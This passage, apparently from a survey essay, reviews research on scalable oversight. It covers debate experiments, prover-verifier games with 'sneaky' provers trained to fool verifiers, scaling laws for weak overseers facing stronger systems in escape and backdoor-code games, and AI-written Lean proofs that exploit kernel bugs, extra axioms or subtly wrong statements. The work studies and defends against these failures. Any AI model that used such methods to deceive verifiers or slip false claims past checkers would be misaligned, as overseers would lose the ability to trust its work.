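In all of these debates the judge weighs a whole transcript, whereas the theorems describe a judge who rules on a single small claim at the end of a long chain. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their version is looser than the theoretical one. The closest test of the theoretical setup is the 2020 experiment by Saunders and others, in which judgements of single steps combined into an unreliable verdict.

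Mistakes about individual steps matter more in a debate than in an ordinary review, because the debaters choose which step the judge sees. Suppose people wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound steps when they see them out of context. An honest argument with 50 steps then has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one step that the judge would wrongly reject. If a dishonest opponent can predict which step that is, they will show it to the judge.

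Small questions may still have an advantage. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered sub-questions without seeing the model's answer did not show the same over-reliance, since they couldn't adopt a wrong answer they hadn't seen. In a debate, however, the judge normally sees what each side claims.

### What a hidden story can stand in for

Researchers hide the story from the judge to make the judge weaker than the debaters on a question whose answer the researchers know. This works, but the judge lacks only the text. The judge reasons as well as the students who debate, and understands the deciding passage as soon as someone quotes it. The setup is closer to a manager questioning two employees who have read a file the manager hasn't than to a person trying to follow an argument that would be too difficult for them even with every document available.

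Both hidden-story teams say this themselves. Michael and colleagues add that some questions may lead capable debaters to arguments too complicated for the judge to understand. Their own questions could hardly have led to such arguments, because they had selected ones on which every careful reader had agreed.

Consultancy is also a deliberately harsh comparison. The consultant defends a falsehood half the time, and Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst-case version of ordinary training on human feedback. If a real assistant were right 95 per cent of the time, someone who accepted everything it said would be right more often than the judges in any of these debates. An overseer of such a system wants help with the other 5 per cent, and average accuracy is a poor measure of whether debate provides it.

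### Average accuracy and the worst prover

Soundness error is the highest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted. Suppose a judge is right about 88 questions in 100, and the other 12 all depend on noticing that the story's narrator is lying. On those 12, the dishonest debater quotes the narrator word for word, the software confirms that the quotations are genuine, and the judge is fooled every time. The judge's average accuracy is 88 per cent, but the soundness error on those 12 questions is 100 per cent. A system that told the truth about the other 88 and lied about those 12 would have all its answers accepted.

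A judge whose mistakes fell at random would also score 88 per cent, so the average alone doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are random. A study may also leave out the questions that would reveal a weakness. Khan and colleagues used about 200 questions in all their experiments with people. If a weakness affects one question in 500, there is a 67 per cent chance that a set of 200 contains no example of it, however many judgements the researchers collect on those questions.

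A better measure than overall accuracy is how often a false answer wins when someone defends it. In a debate, someone always defends the false answer, so this is the judge's error rate. In consultancy, overall accuracy also includes sessions where the consultant defends the right answer, which obscures how often false answers win. In Rahman and colleagues' detailed results, judges ended up right in about 84 per cent of sessions when the consultant was right, but in only 37 per cent when the consultant was wrong.

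| Experiment | False answer wins in debate | False answer wins when its advocate is the only adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 16% | 40% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 22% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 30% | 63% |

When the advocates were skilled, adding an opponent cut the success rate of false answers by half or more, which is the best evidence for debate in any of these studies. But the two rows for Michael and colleagues also show that an error rate measured with one prover can be a poor guide to the error rate with another. Judges accepted 13 per cent of false answers when GPT-4 was their only adviser, but 40 per cent when students advised them on the same kind of question. GPT-4 was bad at lying, so a safety argument based on the first figure would have badly underestimated the second.

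The same could happen to the 16 per cent. Michael and colleagues say that their dishonest debaters may have missed the best strategies, which may partly explain the judges' high accuracy. Khan and colleagues add that training had inclined their models towards honesty, so it is unclear how debate would work with deceptive ones.

### A study that could find obfuscated arguments

Commenting on the post in which he and Brown-Cohen presented prover-estimator debate, Irving complained that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. As a result, he said, too little empirical work had gone into the details.

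Repeating the story experiments with more judges probably wouldn't help, because both debaters can read the whole story and the honest one can usually answer a false claim by quoting a passage. A study has to use questions where neither debater can find the flaw.

Choosing those questions deliberately also makes the study much smaller. Suppose obfuscation is possible on 5 per cent of questions, and that judges are wrong 90 per cent of the time on those and 10 per cent of the time on the rest. Obfuscation then lowers overall accuracy from 90 to 86 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 1,000 debates with obfuscation and 1,000 without. If every question allowed obfuscation, about 20 debates of each kind would be enough, even if obfuscation raised the error rate only from 10 to 50 per cent. A debate between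 people takes roughly two hours of their time in total, so the first study would take about 4,000 hours and the second about 80.

Suitable questions are hard to find. UK AISI has asked researchers to build a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could use obfuscated arguments, and a related UK AISI call invites small trial experiments on how to design human studies. For the related problem of how often stable arguments exist, Jacob Pfau suggests asking whether a given textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Only the debaters see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different, correct proof, so the two sides have to argue about which one a textbook author would find natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

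The judges would also need to see honest arguments that are as long and delicate as the obfuscated ones. Otherwise they could score perfectly by rejecting anything complicated. Before each verdict, the researchers should privately ask the honest debater whether the opposing argument is wrong and where the mistake is. If the debater is sure there is a mistake but can't locate it, the opposing argument is obfuscated. If the debater can locate it and still loses, either the judge is poor or the debater argued badly.

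Barnes wants judges with more knowledge and training, who engage deeply with each case. She would also change the measure of success from beating a comparison condition by a significant margin to reaching the right answer with very high reliability. Showing a significant margin takes many cases, which pushes researchers towards cheap, shallow ones. Under her standard, researchers would need 59 debates in a row without a wrong verdict to be 95 per cent confident that judges err less than one time in 20, and about 300 for one time in 100. The dishonest debaters would have to try hard throughout, with time to prepare and a reward for winning.

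## Experiments with model judges and trained provers

At two hours each, 300 debates between people would take 600 hours. Researchers can run far more debates if a weaker model replaces the human judge. They can also train provers and verifiers against each other, which they would have to do before relying on either. But a model judge may fail in different ways from a person.

### Debates with nothing hidden

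*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used nine sets of questions and about five million model outputs. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. On some tasks the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, as in the story experiments. On others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and was at a disadvantage only because it was less capable.

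Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but did less well against a baseline in which judges answered without help. When the debaters had an article the judges couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When the judges could see everything the debaters could, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate (p = 0.037), any gain for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance, and the weakest judge did better alone. Judges did better with the whole article than with any debate about it, and extra rounds of argument made no clear difference.

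In a variation, the consultant defended the answer it would have given anyway. This is closer to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. The judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. On text questions with nothing hidden, the consultant's own answer was right 84 per cent of the time. If a judge approves, say, 80 per cent of answers regardless of whether they are right, 84 per cent of the approved answers are right, the same proportion as before judging. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

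Kenton and colleagues didn't train their models to debate. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained theirs later in 2024, on question-answering tasks. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) reports that training the debaters made the judge more accurate, but training consultants did not.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. In their version of debate, a strong model solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In consultancy, there is no critic, and the first model defends its work.

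The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 61 per cent of solutions are right, a judge that approves every solution has an accuracy of 61 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Only these pairs combined a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones with a judge that checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge checked less when it had a critic's opinion to rely on. A review of its correct verdicts found that it had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of them without a critic, but in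 only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's checking from those of general ability.

Rebuttals had no measurable benefit: a judge that saw only the solution and the critic's first message did as well as one that read the whole debate. This is compatible with the theory, in which later rounds narrow the dispute to a single step. A critic can often refute a faulty program by naming one input on which it fails, and the judge can check that short proof without any further narrowing.

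*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update from the same team, added mathematics problems and reported that debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. The published scores show debate clearly ahead of a judge that sees only the solution in only four of the eight. On mathematics, one judge scored about 0.75 with debate, 0.75 with the solution alone, and 0.68 with consultancy, where the solver defended its work. Debate beat consultancy in that case only because consultancy lowered the judge's score.

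A commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary, so the procedure is closer to grading with an added step. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version is not adversarial and said they also wanted to test the zero-sum version. The objection matters because soundness concerns provers that try to deceive, and no critic here had a reason to. The judge did much worse when the critic was wrong by accident. In the strongest pair on code, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Questions that mislead a good critic are probably harder for everyone, which would explain part of the drop, but the team still suspects that the judge often accepts the critic's answer without evaluating it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a judge has formal authority while the critic has most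 of the real authority.

Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) studied a less clear-cut task in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*. They found that debate gave a model judge little or no help in spotting sabotaged AI safety research.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly an overseer loses control as the other system becomes more capable. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which equally rated players each win half their games and a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one in 11.

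Models played four games in which a weaker overseer tried to stop a stronger opponent. For each game, the researchers estimated how skill on each side rises with a model's general ability, as measured by a public ranking called Chatbot Arena. They then calculated the overseer's chance of success against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
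|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two stronger models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge does barely better than guessing. Debate looks much safer than the other games because a judge who picks an answer at random is right half the time, while random play in the other games almost never wins.

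These figures assume the best use of intermediaries. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and that the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when the two are equally able. A 400-point gap in ability cancels this advantage, so a single step across it succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer keeps a 200-point lead in each and wins each about 76 per cent of the time, so it wins both about 58 per cent of the time. With three steps, the figure falls to 56 per cent. Intermediaries don't help if the game gives the overseer no advantage to begin with, since one step then succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps only 6 per cent.

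In the debate game, more capable judges performed better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, as expected if extra skill helps the honest and dishonest sides equally. In the code game, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did. Stronger attackers were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

The percentages are rough because they depend on fitted trend lines and on models that researchers had told, not trained, to misbehave. The best current systems are also far more capable than the ones in the study. The framework is more useful for showing what a good protocol should achieve. Engels and colleagues allow for games in which extra ability stops helping, such as tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. Similarly, a lying prover in the graph protocol has a 50% chance of guessing right in each round,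 however capable it is.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

Another way to get a reliable verifier is to train one. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training two neural networks together. The prover always argues for "yes", even when the right answer is "no", and the verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. Their interests coincide when the right answer is "yes", which encourages the prover to find proofs the verifier can use, and conflict when it is "no", which encourages the verifier to resist deception.

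Whether this produces a sound verifier depends on the order in which the two choose their strategies, and on when they learn the question. There are eight possible orders, which fall into four groups:

| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the question | Every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the question | A sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
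| The prover commits first, then the verifier, and both then see the question | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| The verifier sees the question before it commits | The verifier picks the right answer to that question and learns no general rule |

An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on under the given order of play. If the prover commits first, the verifier's rule only has to work against that prover. Any information in the prover's messages would help the verifier catch false claims, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier commits first, the prover can search the verifier's rule for loopholes. Each loophole lowers the verifier's accuracy, so its best choice is a rule without any. The definition of soundness also fixes the verifier first and requires it to withstand every prover.

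Real networks don't take turns like this, because training changes both a little at a time. A verifier can also score well in training only by learning to detect some quirk in this particular prover's messages that gives away its false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the trained verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by searching directly for messages that the verifier would accept.

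In one test, the verifier had to report the colour of a plus sign in a small picture but could look at only part of it. It learned to treat the prover's message as a location and to check what was there. When the plus was the wrong colour, the prover pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected the claim. The frozen verifier's score for resisting false claims was perfect against the further-trained prover and 99 per cent against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored zero because it had learned to accept whatever the prover told it. The paper acknowledges that false proofs the first verifier would accept may still exist but be hard to find.

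### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with language models from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics problems. They wanted solutions that people could check easily, a property they call legibility.

Training only for correct answers, with no reward for being understood, had the opposite effect. The model's accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its writing eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

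The alternative ran in rounds:

1. The researchers train a small verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the main experiment, the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power that went into its initial training.
2. They train one prover model in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns reward for *incorrect* solutions that convince the verifier.
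3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, and start again from the original models.

Within each round, the solutions from both roles became more convincing. In the early rounds, the verifier eventually scored the sneaky solutions as highly as it had scored the helpful ones. The researchers then trained a new verifier on these successful deceptions. As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to succeed.

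The benefit carried over to people, although none had taken part in the game. As the rounds progressed, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and correct much more often. But sneaky solutions became harder for contractors to recognise as wrong. This second result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. If it holds, a small verifier resembles people closely enough that a prover trained to fool it also gets better at fooling them.

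The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover. When the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and produced weak, poorly legible solutions. When the two were the same size, solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. The team couldn't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these problems, but suspected that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

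The researchers also trained separate provers solely to attack the verifiers. After the first round, none of these provers beat the verifiers one hundredth of their size within 8,000 training steps. Smaller verifiers remained vulnerable for several more rounds. The test measures how much training a deception takes, so it can't rule out that an attack would succeed with longer training, such as 20,000 steps. The paper's definition of soundness covers only provers of the same kind as the helpful one, and the researchers say there is no simple way to test a verifier even against all of those.

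All this training also relied on known correct answers. The sneaky prover could earn reward for wrong solutions only because a program could check them against those answers. Developers lack such answers for the questions where oversight is most needed, so they would have to assume that a verifier trained on questions with known answers remains reliable on other questions. This assumption is separate from the debate safety case's premise that training converges on near-optimal play.

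### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

According to Kim and Lee, the helpful prover reached 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. A company in a competitive market might well refuse to accept it, and would then have a more capable model whose work people couldn't check.

Kim and Lee attribute the tax to making one model both solve problems and make its solutions easy to check. They first train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, keeping the solver's final answer. A sneaky version of the translator, which knows the right answer, argues for a wrong one, and the verifier learns to tell the two versions' solutions apart.

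On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent. A model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game, where one model both solves and explains, scored only 22.3 per cent. That gap is far larger than the one in the original experiment. Kim and Lee suggest that part of the reason may be that the ordinary version had no room to reason before writing its proof.

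The experiment shows that translation preserves the solver's answers, but not that people can check them. No human raters took part, though the translations generally became shorter and more structured. About 43 per cent of the solver's answers were wrong, and a faithful translator has to present those too. Training discourages the translator from making wrong answers convincing, but this again requires an answer key. On new questions without an answer key, catching errors depends entirely on the verifier rejecting wrong answers that have been rewritten by a model meant to write clearly.

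A translated proof also may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. In mathematics this is harmless, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. With a contract, however, a clear justification for each clause could pass every check without revealing why the system preferred that clause to another.

### Longer conversations

In the game of Anil and colleagues, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. The message is a written proof, so the game covers at most the problems in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day generalise the game to conversations. With one prover and many rounds, their protocol can in principle cover PSPACE, as classical interactive proofs do, and with a second prover it can cover claims whose written proofs are exponentially long. They also design versions that keep the prover's evidence secret. Their experiments use a small version of the problem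 of telling graphs apart and a task in which language models check whether a program meets its specification.

Hammond and Adam-Day also found a weakness in the earlier theory, which showed that a verifier who commits first ends up with a sound protocol. This result holds only under restrictive assumptions, one of which is that the question fully determines the prover's message. They construct a problem for which a sound protocol exists, but reaching an equilibrium of the game is neither sufficient nor necessary for having one.

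Another difficulty is that machine learning usually minimises the average error, whereas soundness limits the worst case. Hammond and Adam-Day consider training against the worst case instead, but in practice this means the worst question in the training set, and a deceptive prover is not limited to questions in that set.

### Learned verifiers and fixed ones

Noga Amit and colleagues took a different approach in 2024 with self-proving models, in which only the prover learns. The verifier is a fixed algorithm that mathematicians have already proved sound.

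For example, suppose a model gives 21 as the largest number that divides both 252 and 105, and supplies −2 and 5 as proof. The verifier checks that 21 divides both 252 and 105, and that 252 × (−2) + 105 × 5 = 21. Any number that divides both 252 and 105 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger. A false answer can't pass both checks, however intelligent the model is or however it was trained. An answer of 42 fails the first check because 42 doesn't divide 105. An answer of 7 fails the second because it needs two whole numbers that make the sum equal 7, and the sum is always a multiple of 21.

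Bad training therefore makes a self-proving model less useful but no more dangerous, because the model only fails to prove true statements. A badly trained verifier, however, accepts false statements, possibly without anyone noticing. It has been tested only against provers such as the sneaky prover from each earlier round and a few attackers that researchers built, not against a more capable system.

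The disadvantage of a fixed verifier is that someone has to know how to write it. People can write one for arithmetic and for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, but no one has an algorithm for deciding whether a contract is fair. Most of the work that people want to oversee is like the contract and needs a learned verifier.

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language have a definite standard of correctness but no simple algorithm for applying it. In 2025 Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models on such proofs at large scale. They trained one model to find faults in a proof and grade it, then used its grades to reward another model for writing proofs. A grader rewarded only for giving the right grade might invent faults to justify a low one, so the team also trained a model to check whether the faults were real.

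This second check makes sense because confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. But it mainly protects correct proofs from false objections, which helps completeness. If the critic overlooks a fault, the model that checks its criticisms has nothing to examine, and the faulty proof is accepted. Running many critics would not help with a fault that they all miss, just as adding human reviewers doesn't correct a misconception they share.

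## Sound and unsound checking in actual use

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a fixed program check every step, instead of relying on critics that might all miss the same fault. In 2026 AI systems wrote formal proofs of some very hard theorems. These are the closest practical examples so far of a weak verifier checking a powerful, untrusted prover.

### How a small program checks a long proof

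Most of these proofs use Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Its design, as Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, explains, puts all the trust in a small program called the kernel, which checks proofs from sources that nobody needs to trust. A proof goes through four steps:

1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, mostly as short commands such as "simplify this expression".
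3. A large part of Lean expands the commands into a complete proof, in which every step applies one basic rule.
4. The kernel goes through the complete proof and rejects it if any step breaks a rule.

The kernel treats a proof of "if A then B" as a procedure that turns a proof of A into a proof of B. When an argument uses this procedure to reach B, the kernel checks that the input is a proof of A, not of something that merely resembles A. It can make millions of these comparisons without understanding what the theorem is about.

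The software that expands the commands is complicated and may contain errors, but the kernel rejects a faulty expansion. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, describes that software as untrusted by design.

In complexity theory, this is a written proof rather than an interactive one. The kernel reads the whole proof, so it doesn't need to ask questions or toss coins, and if the kernel has no bugs, its soundness error is zero. The drawback is that the prover must write out every step.

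### The record in 2026

In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof filled 129 pages and took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading those lines at one per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days.

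Checking the proof was itself a large computation. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a human effort to formalise the theorem, describes it in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His own computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary use of a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

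In October the company Axiom Math announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days. The work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

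OpenAI's release that month was broader and less uniform. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and about 45 per cent of them came with Lean code. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

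None of the withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean, because there was really only one error, and 55 per cent of the manuscripts had no code, so the error was more likely than not to fall among them anyway. A better reason for confidence is that Lean's kernel checks every sign in a formal proof. A wrong sign either breaks a step or is in the statement being proved, where a person has to notice it.

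### Whether the statement means what people intended

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about any formal proof, especially one that an AI system wrote, and the first is whether the formal statement is the intended one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists the other three: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

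Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false in Lean. The statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. It fails because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will store the statement, but the kernel will reject any proof of it, and anyone trying to prove it will eventually discover the problem.

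The dangerous mistakes are those that make a statement too easy to prove. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one using Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. A statement that requires two primes whose sum minus the target is 0 therefore looks like an exact match for the conjecture, but it also allows any sum that is too small. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even target from 6 upwards. Six versions of the kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 targets by ordinary arithmetic, and 3 + 3 gave the right sum only for 6.

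An expert reading that line would probably spot the problem. The risk grows with the amount of code someone has to read to understand the statement, which varies enormously and has little to do with the length of the proof. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line or two. Buzzard mentions a statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The file with Axiom's classification statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter. At a minute a line, an expert would need about 93 hours to read those. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups in the classification.

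He thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning is sound but covers only one kind of mistake. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a definition that let extra groups onto the list would only make the theorem easier to prove, so a proof doesn't rule out that mistake.

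Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's manuscripts that have Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it released the collection before some of the formal proofs were complete. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper's title could easily think that Lean had checked the main theorem.

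Even when the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the written proof remains unchecked. A mathematician often writes an argument in ordinary language and an AI system then translates it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that the system only has to produce something the kernel accepts, so it can repair or replace a faulty step without anyone knowing. They examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. This may not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it should matter to someone who wants to reuse an idea from the paper, because the kernel did not check that idea.

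Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result applies to a program that must handle every possible text, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one formal statement with one sentence, which is the task left to people.

### Axioms and dishonest proofs

Every formal proof starts from axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Mathematics in Lean normally uses three standard ones, but a file can add others. A prover that added Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom could "prove" the conjecture in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the axiom. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem, so anyone who runs it can see the added axiom.

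Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows what can happen if nobody checks which axioms a proof uses. His proof is a few lines of nonsense that rely on a bug in a function for extracting parts of a text, yet Lean's editor put its usual blue ticks beside it. The kernel was not at fault, and the trick can be detected from the list of axioms, which includes an extra one.

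The Lean guidance distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and it treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. The user supplies the intended statement in a separate file, and comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. Like the definition of soundness, this precaution covers whatever the prover might do, without assuming that AI systems intend to deceive.

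### When the checker itself is wrong

All of this depends on the kernel being correct. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, the main independent checker, which a different programmer had written in a different language.

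Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a prover that used this proof could have proved anything. De Moura explains that the kernel omitted one check when handling a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda made that check, but an unrelated flaw let the bad expression through. Nanoda's developers had fixed their flaw a week earlier, but the disproof passed an older version. Lean's developers had a repair for the kernel within an hour of the report. The official notice, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), states that the kernel flaw could defeat comparator as well.

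It was the second such repair in a week. Patrick Hulin had found another kernel flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) says that comparator was safe from that flaw.

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared using such a checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Within days, OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam used an AI system specialised in security to search the kernel for more mistakes. It found several, and nanoda caught every one. Paulson's statement may still be literally true, because these mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from a proof that had fooled anybody, but they show that a second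 checker can protect against real mistakes in a kernel.

A second checker helps more when it fails in different ways from the first. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), a checker he is gradually proving correct, had already exposed one soundness bug in Lean, but it shared the Collatz flaw because its handling of those definitions was copied from the official kernel. Two checkers with unrelated flaws protect well against accidents but less well against a prover that looks for flaws in both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

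Lean's developers responded by adding more proof checkers, known as kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four extra kernels that now come with Lean, all of which a user can run with one command. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. This is circular, because the old kernel checked that proof. The proof also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. To guard against compiler faults, the team wrote another version in the programming language Rust and proved that it follows the same algorithm. A false theorem would now have to get past several programs built in different ways.

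De Moura says that the present method of running outside checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects. One repository already exceeds 50 million lines, and some Lean users are proposing libraries of more than a billion. Outside checks are therefore hardest to run on the largest proofs, which are also the ones people are least able to read.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that within a year an AI-written proof of a significant result will pass comparator, and that experienced Lean users will need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The bet covers subtly wrong statements as well as bugs. A two-day delay would do mathematics little harm, but it would matter more if someone had meanwhile acted on the theorem, for example by switching on a system that the proof supposedly showed to be safe.

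### Cryptographic proofs and predictable questions

Cryptographers use descendants of interactive proofs commercially. A blockchain can confirm thousands of transactions by checking one short proof that another computer processed them correctly. Millions of people may rely on such a proof, and the prover can't exchange messages with each of them.

The usual solution is a technique that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. The prover feeds its first message into a hash function, which scrambles any text into a number that looks random. That number serves as the verifier's first question. The prover answers it, hashes the conversation so far to get the next question, and repeats this until the transcript is complete. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the answers.

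Replacing the verifier's live challenges with a hash weakens the check, because a prover working alone can start again as often as it likes. In the sum-check example with a field of 101 elements, a lying prover had up to about a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection in a live conversation, where it gets one attempt. With a hash, it can try 60 different opening lies in private and publish only the transcript that worked, which raises a 5 per cent chance to about 95 per cent. Larger fields solve this by making each attempt much less likely to succeed. If the chance per attempt is below one in 10³⁷, a prover that had made a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would still almost certainly have failed.

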